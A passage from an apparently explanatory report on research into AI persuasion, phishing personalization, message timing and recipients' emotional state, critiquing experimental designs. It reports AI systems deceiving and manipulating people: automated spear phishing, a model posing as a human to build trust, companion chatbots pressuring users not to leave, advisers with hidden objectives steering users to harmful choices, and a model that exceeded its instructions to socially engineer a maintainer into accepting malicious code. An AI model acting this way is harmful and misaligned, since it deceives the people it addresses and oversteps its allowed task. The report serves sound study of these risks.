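Caffier and colleagues warn that wrong personalization may be worse than none. Their clearest evidence is how participants rated and reacted to the model's posts. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of the model's generic posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale, its correctly personalized posts at 4.93 and its wrongly personalized posts at 4.55. Likes and dislikes showed the same pattern. The evidence from donations is much weaker, because donations did not differ significantly between wrongly personalized and generic posts in either experiment, whether the model or a human wrote them.

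The model's correctly personalized posts were rated 0.38 points higher than its wrongly personalized ones but no higher than its generic ones, so the entire difference came from the harm done by a bad match. A researcher who left out the generic posts would report that personalization improved ratings by 0.38 points. Matz and colleagues compared matched with mismatched advertisements in two of their three Facebook campaigns, so those results could have the same explanation.

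A sender deciding whether to personalize a message would have to weigh how much a correct guess about the recipient helps against how much a wrong one hurts. Correct guesses did not improve ratings of the model's posts. In the second experiment, they raised donations slightly, and wrong guesses barely lowered them. The experiment probably exaggerates how much an error usually hurts, since most real profiles are wrong about one or two facts rather than everything.

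### A friend's name on the email

Tailoring seems far more powerful in phishing. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues at Indiana University used public social network pages to find out which students were friends, then sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend. A comparison group received one from a stranger with a university address. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the student entered valid university login details on a site that didn't belong to the university.

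The email succeeded with 349 of 487 students (72 percent) when it seemed to come from a friend, and with 15 of 94 (16 percent) when it seemed to come from a stranger. With a friend as the apparent sender, the success rate was 56 percentage points higher, or 4.5 times as high, and the odds of success were about 13 times as high. The figure to compare with the 1.81 from the debates with GPT-4 is the 13, although the two experiments measured very different things.

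Both groups came from the same student population, so selection does not explain the difference. The researchers needed to know only one relationship, not the students' personalities, and they did not need a cleverer message. A grader who saw only the body of the email would have missed what made it work.

More recent experiments have tested whether language models can write such emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 112 participants. The share who clicked was 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing emails and 30 to 44 percent for emails written by GPT-4. It was 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using rules drawn from the study of deception, and 43 to 81 percent for emails that combined GPT-4 with those rules. With only about 28 people per group, the experiment gives a rough ordering at best.

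Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) then automated the research as well as the writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they used models to collect public information about 101 volunteers and write to each of them individually. Phishing aimed at a particular person is called spear phishing. The information was accurate and useful for 88 percent of the volunteers.

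| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Personalized by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, each person accounts for about four percentage points, so the experiment can't establish that AI is exactly as good as an expert. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and 54 percent. The gap doesn't show how much the personal information contributed, because the ordinary emails also differed from the others in their writing and subject. Adding a group that received equally well-written AI emails with no personal facts would have isolated the effect of that information.

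In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Models Be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for them. The two experiments used different emails as well as different people, and only the earlier emails drew on research into each recipient. Comparing this result with the earlier 54 percent therefore can't show whether older people are harder to deceive. To learn whether age matters, Heiding and Lermen would have had to send the same emails to younger people too.

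### Why clicks respond more than opinions

Part of the explanation is that different kinds of personal data help the writer in different ways. A model can use someone's age and party to guess which arguments that person might like. But a good generic message about housing or immigration already contains arguments that appeal to many people, so the guess may add little. A friend's name changes what the recipient thinks the message is and gives them a reason to trust the sender, which no argument in the email could easily do.

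Personal details may also work mainly by getting the recipient's attention. Suppose a familiar name or a mention of someone's employer doubles the chance that a person engages with a message (*a* in the previous section) but doesn't change the chance that an engaged reader complies (*q*). Adding that detail would double an email's success rate but have no effect among paid volunteers, who read the message anyway. The phishing experiments measure the product of *a* and *q*. Researchers who find no benefit from tailoring among paid readers therefore can't rule out a benefit among people who are free to delete the message.

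The requests also differ. Clicking a link takes a second, and the recipient may see it as finding out more rather than agreeing to anything. Changing a position on immigration may mean giving up a view that fits with many others. But a click is also much further from harm than a payment is. Even the two best-known phishing figures measure different acts. The 72 percent figure from Jagatic and colleagues is for students who entered their login details, while the 54 percent figure from the experiment with 101 volunteers is for clicks.

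The strength of the comparison message may matter most of all. The table shows what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Personalized message | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 with demographic and political details | GPT-4 without them | Support for a policy |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal details | Human debater without them | Agreement after a debate |
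| Caffier and colleagues | Post for the reader's profile | Generic post, or post for the opposite profile | Donations, reactions and ratings |
| Jagatic and colleagues | Email from an apparent friend | Email from a stranger at the university | Login details entered |
| Heiding, Lermen and colleagues | Email based on research into the person | Ordinary phishing email | Click |

The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which the same model wrote both the tailored and untailored messages, found no benefit from tailoring. The experiments that found much larger effects compared tailored messages with ones a skilled sender could easily improve on, such as an ordinary phishing email or a note from a stranger. An experiment by White and colleagues, cited by Caffier and colleagues, has the same weakness. Personalized conversations with a chatbot increased charitable donations, but the comparison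 conversations were about an unrelated subject, so simply talking about charity could have caused the increase.

This makes it hard to say how much of the difference between opinions and clicks is real. A friend's name probably has a large effect however good the comparison email is, because good writing can't make a stranger seem like a friend. Using facts about a person's job or interests could improve on a well-written generic email by much less than the gap between 12 and 54 percent.

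In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute says her team prefers randomized experiments with people to automated tests, because how well an argument works depends on the user and the context. Randomization solves the problem Eckles and colleagues identified, but researchers still have to choose a fair comparison.

### What a model can find out

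Most participants in the tailoring experiments told the researchers about themselves. Fraudsters and campaigns rarely have that help, so how much these results matter in practice depends on how much a model can find out without asking. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization* by having models infer facts such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right up to 95 percent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators.

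The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's work with more than 80,000 participants. Its main findings include that AI models can infer facts about users and can outperform human experts at persuasion. These two abilities are worth testing separately, because a model might guess a user's income correctly without becoming more persuasive, as the results on political tailoring suggest, or it might use one fact very effectively.

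A chatbot can also get people to volunteer information. In an experiment described in King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), chatbots designed to extract personal details led users to reveal up to 12.5 times as much. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with a model about relationships every day for five days. One version of the model knew nothing about them, another remembered summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long survey they had completed. People's sense of closeness to the model depended more on repeated contact than on personalization, but the personalized versions changed how they shared information and sought advice. The researchers did not test whether a model that remembered more could persuade people more.

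Some people reveal their problems only under a pseudonym. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person, such as a Hacker News account and a LinkedIn profile. In their best result, 90 percent of the proposed matches were correct, and the models found 68 percent of the true matches. The best method without a language model found almost none. A person who writes about debt under a pseudonym may therefore be much easier to identify than they expect.

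In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent compile dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources anyone can search online. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that a typical one would have taken a person 30 hours to compile. In one case, the agent dated the starts and ends of a volunteer's relationships closely enough to expose an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

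Cheaper information should help selection more than tailoring, because selection can require more dossiers. Tailoring messages to 100 people takes 100 dossiers, but finding the 100 susceptible people in the town of 1,000 may take a dossier on everyone. That might not have been worthwhile at the old price. After an eighteenfold fall in cost, 1,000 dossiers cost slightly more than half what 100 did before.

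Mistakes also matter less when selecting people than when tailoring messages. The imperfect selector in the worked example still nearly doubled the number of victims because each wrong choice only used up a contact, whereas a wrong guess in a tailored message may put the reader off. This is another reason to doubt that experiments on tailoring have measured the main use of personal information.

A model may even find the right person to target without being asked. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went outside its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It used social engineering, which is deception aimed at getting someone to compromise security. The maintainer could approve the code, which most people couldn't have done however persuasive the message was.

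### The missing experiment

None of the AI persuasion experiments described here keeps the text the same, varies who receives it and measures the benefit of choosing recipients well. The closest is the Facebook campaign for the beauty retailer, which showed the same advertisements to introverts and extraverts. But Facebook decided which members of each audience saw them, and no group saw an unrelated advertisement for comparison. If extraverts bought more, they might have done so anyway.

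Research on customer loyalty shows why that last problem is serious. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) combined machine learning with two field experiments on keeping customers, and found that those most likely to leave were not necessarily those the company's offer was most likely to keep. A fraudster might similarly find that people in the worst financial trouble are too short of money to pay a fee, or have become wary after several scams. Being vulnerable to harm is different from being easy to persuade, so a sender would have to know which one a profile predicts.

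An experiment on selection could use the charity posts or any other harmless request. Researchers would write one message and recruit a large, varied group of people. Before anyone read the message, the researchers would give a language model some information about each person and have it rank them by how likely the message was to change their behavior. They would then show each person either the message or a neutral text, chosen at random. The benefit of selection is the message's effect among the people at the top of the ranking minus its average effect on everyone.

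The neutral text is essential for separating the message's effect from people's existing willingness to donate. Suppose 5 percent of all participants donate after reading the message and 1 percent donate without it, a four-point effect. Among the tenth of people whom the model ranks highest, suppose 20 percent donate with the message and 16 percent without it. The effect is still four points, because the model has selected people who were already more likely to donate. A researcher who looked only at donations after the message would wrongly conclude that selection had quadrupled its success. The distinction matters less for fraud, because hardly anyone pays a fraudster who hasn't contacted them.

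The researchers could add a tailored version of the message and assign it at random within the same group. They could then compare the same text sent to random people, the same text sent to selected people, and tailored text sent to each group. If selection increased the effect from 4 points to 8 while tailoring increased it only to 4.5, testers would have good reason to work more on varying the audience than on personalizing the text.

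## Does timing matter apart from what is said?

A sender chooses when to send a message as well as what it says and who receives it. The same email about health insurance may look suspicious to the same employee in March but routine in the week when the company's staff choose their plans.

Timing can mean how well a message fits what the recipient is doing or expecting, how far into a relationship a request comes, or how quickly the recipient has to decide. Some evidence exists on each, but most researchers have changed the wording along with the timing, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

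### Fit with what the recipient expects

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and count how many click. In exercises at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, click rates ranged from 3.2 to 49.3 percent. A single click rate is hard to interpret, because a low one could mean careful staff or an unconvincing email.

NIST researchers developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, explain how to apply it. The rater first counts warning signs in the email, such as misspellings or a sender's address that doesn't match the name. Up to eight count as "few" and 15 or more as "many". The rater then judges the email's premise alignment, which is how closely its story matches the recipients' work and circumstances. This depends on five elements,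 each scored from 0 to 8:

- *E₁*: resemblance to a real workplace process
- *E₂*: relevance to the recipients' jobs
- *E₃*: fit with current events, inside or outside the workplace
- *E₄*: worry about what will happen if they don't click
- *E₅*: earlier training or warnings about such emails

Training makes an email easier to spot, so the rater subtracts the last score from the others:

*Premise alignment* = *E₁* + *E₂* + *E₃* + *E₄* − *E₅*

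A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, and 18 or more is strong.

The third element, current events, depends on when the email arrives. Dawkins and Jacobs give the example of an email about an office winter party, which would score low on this element in midsummer. Suppose it scores 4 for process, 4 for relevance, 2 for consequences and 0 for training. It might score 0 for current events in July, for a total of 10, and 8 in December, for a total of 18. If the email contains few warning signs, its rating rises from "moderately difficult" to "very difficult" without any change to the text.

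These scores are a rater's judgments, so the example shows how NIST's researchers think timing works, not how large its effect is. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale with about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology firm and found that emails rated harder to detect drew more clicks. That supports the scale as a whole, but the rating combines the warning signs with all five elements, so the result can't show how much the date contributed.

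### What a large workplace study can show

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures. It covers simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, during 2023. The 19,789 employees knew the center ran such exercises but not when an email would come. Each received one email a month for eight months, from a set of ten. The table shows six of the ten emails.

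| Subject of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.8% |
| Open enrollment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The most successful email fooled about 17 times the share of recipients that the least successful one did, while the training that Ho and colleagues evaluated lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers, told SC Media that "whoever controls the lures controls the failure rates". Gaining trust was still an obstacle, since more than two thirds of the staff did not fall for even the email about vacation policy.

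The spread cannot be attributed to timing alone, because the emails also differed in subject, wording and apparent sender. The email about vacation policy was four times as successful as the one about open enrollment, though both concerned benefits. Perhaps an enrollment email is believable only at certain times of year, while people think about vacations all year. But staff may also care more about vacations, or the vacation email may have looked more authentic.

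Ho and colleagues randomly divided employees into four tracks that received the emails in different orders, so the same email could reach similar groups in different months. They used this design to separate the effect of training from the effects of the month and the email. Comparing one email's click rate across months would also show whether its success depended on the month, but the published table averages each email's results over all the months in which it went out.

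The results do show that people who avoid one phishing email may still click on a later one. In the first month, 9.7 percent of employees clicked, but by the eighth, 56 percent had clicked at least once. If every employee had been equally likely to click, at the overall average of about 13 percent per email, roughly 67 percent would have clicked on at least one of the eight emails. The actual figure is lower, but it is still too high for a small group of unusually gullible people to account for most of the clicks. For many employees, clicking must have depended on the email's subject or on what they were doing when it arrived.

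### What the recipient is doing

In *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (2025), Xuecong Lu and colleagues varied the recipient's situation separately from the email. They ran two online experiments with more than 900 people, who judged emails while remembering either a two-digit or an eight-digit number. Those remembering eight digits were worse at spotting phishing. Lu told the University at Albany that much earlier research assumes people are "sitting quietly and focused when a phishing email arrives".

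A short reminder to look out for phishing improved people's accuracy, especially with emails that offered a reward. According to Binghamton University, emails that threatened a loss were the hardest to detect in every condition. These results are good evidence that the same text can succeed more often when the reader is busy. However, remembering digits is an artificial way to keep people busy, and people who have agreed to judge emails are already looking for something wrong. The effect could be larger in an office, where people haven't been asked to check their emails for phishing.

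Most tests of language models put recipients in the quiet conditions Lu described. A volunteer who has set aside ten minutes for a conversation may notice a weak argument that they would miss between meetings.

### Trust before a request

In romance and investment fraud, the request for money usually comes late. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them human trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to take part. The interviewees described an initial contact, then weeks or months of friendly or romantic conversation, and finally an invitation to invest. Victims saw apparent early profits before the demands grew. Many lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

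In one criminal operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on the stages before any request for money. This labor was presumably profitable, but that doesn't prove that waiting makes each victim more likely to comply. The workers also used the early conversations to drop people who seemed poor or skeptical, so the people who eventually received a request were a selected group, and some of them might have agreed sooner.

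Gressel and colleagues also simulated the trust-building stage to compare a language model with human operators. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, posing as a person. Both partners followed a week-long plan for building trust, and the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

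Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the model significantly more than the human partner (*p* = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. They also sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Forty-six percent installed the app the model suggested, compared with 18 percent for the human partner.

The percentages represent about ten people and four people. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but an exact two-sided test for paired data would reach the usual 5 percent threshold only if all four people who installed the human partner's app had also installed the model's. The apps also differed, with the model recommending a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle game. The evidence for the finding about trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for the finding about compliance.

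The human partners were recruited from a university and given six hours of training, though Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, describes them as scammers. Real fraudsters have months of practice and might have done better. The volunteers also had to keep talking, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. Gressel and colleagues say the compliance rates do not predict financial losses.

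The experiment's main limitation for studying timing is that both partners it compares made all their requests on the seventh day. No volunteer received the same request on the first day, so the experiment can't show whether a week of conversation made people more willing to comply.

It does show what a test of single messages can miss. Asking about someone's day or remembering a family member's name is ordinary kindness, so a grader would have no reason to object. The request to install an app also looks harmless. The deception lies in the false identity and the purpose of the friendship, which no single message reveals.

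Gressel and colleagues checked this with three companies' content filters. They generated 250 week-long conversations that imitated the early stages of romance fraud and ran the filters on each message. The filters correctly identified none of the conversations, and the few they flagged were false alarms about innocent remarks. One filter, however, caught 97.6 percent of simulated tax scams, which rely on short, threatening messages. Two of the three filters were built mainly to detect abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. The conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter run on a whole relationship's messages, including the ending, might do much better.

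Earlier contact can matter even when nobody is building a relationship. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for people who had not clicked. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when the two emails used similar appeals.

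Each click also opened a training page, so the estimate combines the effect of clicking with the effect of the training. Still, it suggests that an email's success depends partly on which emails came before it. A tester who sends each volunteer only one message can't measure that effect.

### Pressure to decide now

Of the ways a sender can use timing, graders can most easily see a demand for a quick decision, because the sender usually states the deadline. False urgency was one of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted in their conversations about public policy, but it is less clear whether the tactic works.

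On the Phish Scale, a sense of urgency or a limited-time offer counts as a warning sign, which makes an email easier to detect. But an email that makes people worry about the consequences of not clicking scores higher for premise alignment, which makes it harder to detect. A threatening deadline could therefore raise or lower the difficulty rating, depending on the rest of the email.

Workplace evidence is also mixed. In a study of about 62,000 British employees, cited in Hydari and colleagues' review, appeals to urgency and authority increased clicks. But at UC San Diego Health, the email about a suspended account was the least successful of the ten, although losing access to email sounds more urgent than a new vacation policy. Staff may have learned to distrust account warnings because phishing often uses them. The emails also differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that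 urgency itself put people off.

Urgency may also work differently on someone who already trusts the sender. People interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described frauds in which the pressure to invest quickly came after the victim had formed a relationship with the scammer and seen apparent profits. If researchers test deadlines only on people who don't know the sender, they may underestimate the effect on someone who has been friends with the sender for months.

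A grader can see a deadline in the text of a message but not one in the recipient's life. Both readers of the hypothetical job offer faced the sender's deadline, but only one had rent due on Friday. Whether the resulting fear makes people easier to persuade is a question about their emotional state.

Pressure can come from timing as well as wording. A model's rapid replies may leave people less time to think of objections, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggested after their experiments with debaters.

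### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps are a case where the model itself responds to a particular moment. Their chatbots act as friends or partners, and many of the apps earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

Researchers tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the companion's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the companion would suffer alone. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used emotional pressure,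 so companies can build companions that let users leave without it.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on those from the apps. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

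| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
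| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in the number of messages. The gain in time was about 80 seconds, which is small for one conversation but could add up for someone who talks to a companion every day.

The hint worked by making people curious, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. When the companion pretended to grab them, a third of those who kept writing objected or expressed discomfort.

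The anger could drive customers away. People who read the plea or the pretended restraint were much more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. But the hint kept people longest and did not significantly increase either, so a company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove its most effective tactic.

All the replies came right after a goodbye, so the experiment shows that wording matters at that point, but not that the goodbye made people more susceptible. A plea halfway through a conversation might have prolonged it just as much.

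In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the timing. They had 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, then compared the hint with a neutral farewell. The hint worked equally well after either length of chat. This is evidence against the idea that manipulation always needs time to build trust, though ten extra minutes with a chatbot is very different from a long relationship. A hint that arouses curiosity may also need less trust than a plea for sympathy.

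### Is timing only another feature of the text?

Someone who prefers to score messages could argue that most of this is still about content, because a tester who read the whole conversation would see the goodbye, the stated deadline and the week of friendly messages.

This is largely right for testing how a model behaves. A developer can find manipulative farewells by adding goodbyes to its test conversations, without recruiting participants. It can also score complete conversations instead of individual replies. A benchmark such as DarkBench, which stops after one reply, would find these farewells only if some of its prompts were goodbyes.

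The argument fails when applied to a message's effect on the recipient. The winter party email contains the same words in July and December, but it may affect recipients differently. The volunteers with eight digits to remember judged the same kinds of email as those with two, so no transcript would explain the difference in their accuracy.

Companies that send phone notifications already treat timing as a separate decision from wording. Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, reviews research on notification systems and distinguishes choosing the audience, the item to promote, the time to send and the wording. Agrawal warns that companies often credit the wording with gains that came from better timing or targeting. In a better-controlled test, the delivery company DoorDash promoted the same items and changed only the wording, which raised engagement by 1.8 percent.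 Testing timing would require sending the same notification at different times.

Sometimes, though, the effects of timing and wording can't be fully separated. Agrawal gives the example of a food notification that mentions the rainy evening on which it arrives. Those words would be useless on a sunny morning. Suppose a plain notification gets a 2 percent response on a sunny morning and 3 percent on a rainy evening, while the one about the rain gets 2 percent and 8 percent. Changing the time adds one percentage point for the plain version and six for the other, so the effect of timing depends on the wording. A tester who sent both versions in the morning would conclude that the wording made no difference.

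### Keeping the words and changing the moment

Few researchers have randomly varied when a message arrives while keeping its words the same. The digit experiment and the chat experiment come closest, but the first used an artificial task and the second studied relationships that were only 5 or 15 minutes long.

An employer that already runs phishing simulations could test whether an email gets more clicks when its topic fits the calendar. It would prepare one email about choosing a health plan and another about a shared document, neither mentioning a date. It would randomly assign each employee one of the emails and a time to receive it, either the week when staff choose their plans or three months later. The shared-document email is needed because people may click more in one week than another for other reasons, such as a recent security warning. The effect of fit is the change in clicks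 on the health-plan email between the two times, minus the change in clicks on the shared-document email.

If three of the four groups clicked 8 percent of the time and the group with the well-timed health email clicked 12 percent, the employer would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 6,400 in total, or a third of the employees in Ho and colleagues' data.

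To study trust, researchers could repeat the week of conversations but randomly assign the request to install an app to the first, fourth or seventh day. They would have to count everyone who enrolled, including those who left before their request was due. Ten of the 32 people in Gressel and colleagues' experiment withdrew. If researchers compared everyone asked on the first day with only those who remained on the seventh, waiting could look effective only because the less interested people had left.

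A companion experiment could send the same plea halfway through a conversation or after a goodbye, with a neutral sentence at the same two points for comparison. If the plea prolonged conversations equally in both places, a goodbye would be only one of many occasions for manipulation. If it worked only after the goodbye, researchers who tested it mid-conversation would wrongly conclude it was harmless.

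## Does the recipient's emotional state change the result?

Someone who has just lost a job may be easier to persuade than they were a month earlier, and a chatbot that learns about the job loss may write them a different message. Either effect can occur without the other. If losing a job makes people easier to persuade, a sender can benefit from finding them, even with a model that writes the same message to everyone. If only the model's wording changes, the new message may not persuade anyone who would have resisted the old one.

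Researchers have mostly studied the two claims separately. The main experiment on emotion and fraud is small and predates today's chatbots. The largest study of how models respond to people in difficulty is recent, but it had no human recipients.

### Why strong feelings might matter

Research on emotion and fraud often draws on economist George Loewenstein's account of "visceral factors", such as hunger, craving, pain, anger and fear. In this account, an intense feeling crowds out almost every goal except relieving it. People focus on whatever might bring relief, and on the present rather than the future. A reader desperate about Friday's rent might think about the wages promised in a job scam and never ask why an employer would charge a fee.

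Loewenstein also argued that people give too little weight to feelings they are not currently having, even ones they know well. If so, testers can't find out what people would do in a panic by asking them while they are calm. It would also explain why fraudsters demand an immediate answer, since strong feelings fade.

But emotions differ in their effects. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear did the opposite. A frightened reader might refuse a risky investment but pay quickly for something that promises safety. Good moods may matter too. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a review of research on phone and online fraud, reports that people in a positive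 mood are more sensitive to possible gains and less attentive to risks. A tester who wanted to vary "emotion" would therefore have to choose a specific emotion and match it to the offer.

### Misleading advertisements after a rigged game

Kircanski and colleagues tested the idea by provoking emotions in the laboratory. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a computer game. Players won money, or avoided losing it, by pressing a key quickly enough.

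The researchers rigged the game to influence players' emotions. To cause excitement, they had players lose a fairly large sum, such as $5, then gradually win money to the sound of applause or a cash register. To cause anger, they had players win a large sum, then gradually lose money to the sound of booing or a buzzer. In the calm version, players won or lost very little and heard no sounds.

After each of eight rounds, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading. One advertisement exaggerated how much fuel an automotive product would save. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost were not a factor.

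Excited (*p* = 0.021) and angry (*p* = 0.019) participants were more inclined to buy than calm ones, but they did not find the advertisements significantly more believable. This fits Loewenstein's account, in which a feeling can change what people want to do without changing what they believe. A tester who measured only beliefs would have missed the effect. Anger also helped explain why people kept writing to companion chatbots that tried to keep them talking after they said goodbye.

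The effect of emotion did not differ significantly between the age groups. Older people were more inclined to buy overall, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for measures of memory, mental speed and vocabulary. An earlier brief on the same experiment, *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, reported the effect only in older people because it was significant among them but not among younger people. That alone doesn't show that the two groups responded differently.

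The experiment's main weakness is that its results come only from the 139 of 231 participants who reacted to the game as intended. The researchers kept the roughly 55 percent of the excitement and anger groups whose feelings rose by at least half a point on the study's scale, and the 71 percent of the calm group whose feelings did not rise that much.

The effect was weaker among participants who did not react as intended, as we would expect if emotion caused it, but existing differences between participants could also explain this. Random assignment makes the full groups similar, but not these subsets, so the researchers were comparing people whose feelings change easily with people whose feelings stay steady. If excitable people are more interested in buying things in any mood, they would have reported more interest in the products even if the game had no effect on their decisions. The researchers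 chose the half-point threshold in advance, which stopped them from picking a convenient one afterward but doesn't solve this problem.

The experiment also differs from the job offer. Participants spent no money, and they were told to ignore cost, which removed the pressure that someone behind on rent would feel. Their emotions came from a game unrelated to the products, whereas a fraudster often provokes a feeling and then offers to relieve it, which could make the real effect larger. The "may" in the article's title is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

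### What fraud victims have in common

Surveys and complaint records cover real losses, but they make it hard to tell what caused them. For example, Alberts (2026) notes in *Spot the Scam* that older adults seem more susceptible because they are more likely to report losing money to scams, but that research is mixed on whether they are easier to deceive or only more likely to report it. Even if they are easier to deceive, age itself might not be the cause. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, lists unfamiliarity with fraudsters' technology, lack of internet experience and trust in official logos among the proposed explanations.

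The same problem is harder to resolve for loneliness and recent misfortune. Suppose a survey found that people who had lost money to fraud in the past year were twice as likely as others to describe themselves as lonely. Loneliness might have made them more vulnerable to fraud, by making a stranger's attention more welcome or by leaving them with nobody to ask for a second opinion. But the fraud might also have caused the loneliness, since someone who loses their savings to a person who pretended to love them has good reason to feel lonely afterward and may avoid friends out of shame.

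A third event could also cause both. The death of a spouse can leave someone lonely and with an insurance payout that attracts fraudsters. Job loss can also increase exposure, because people looking for work read many more job offers, including fraudulent ones. They might lose money more often than employed people even if they were equally good at spotting each fraud. In the formula for harm, they would have received more messages at the same *p*.

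Researchers could establish whether loneliness came before the losses by asking people about loneliness first and recording who lost money over the next two years. The bereavement and the extra job offers would still be possible explanations. To rule those out, researchers would need to know how many fraudulent messages each person received, or send everyone the same harmless test message.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

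Some chatbot experiments have come closer to the decisions that fraudsters exploit. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people get advice from GPT-4o about either purchases or emotional problems. These included buying a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and dealing with low self-esteem or a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist, a subscription with hidden costs, or blaming oneself.

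Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers. The neutral adviser tried to help. The second had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good option. The third had the same objective plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt, charm and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

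| Decisions | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 percent for the neutral adviser and 62.3 percent for the hidden objective, but the gap is still large. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a harmful option about five to eight times in the version published in September 2026.

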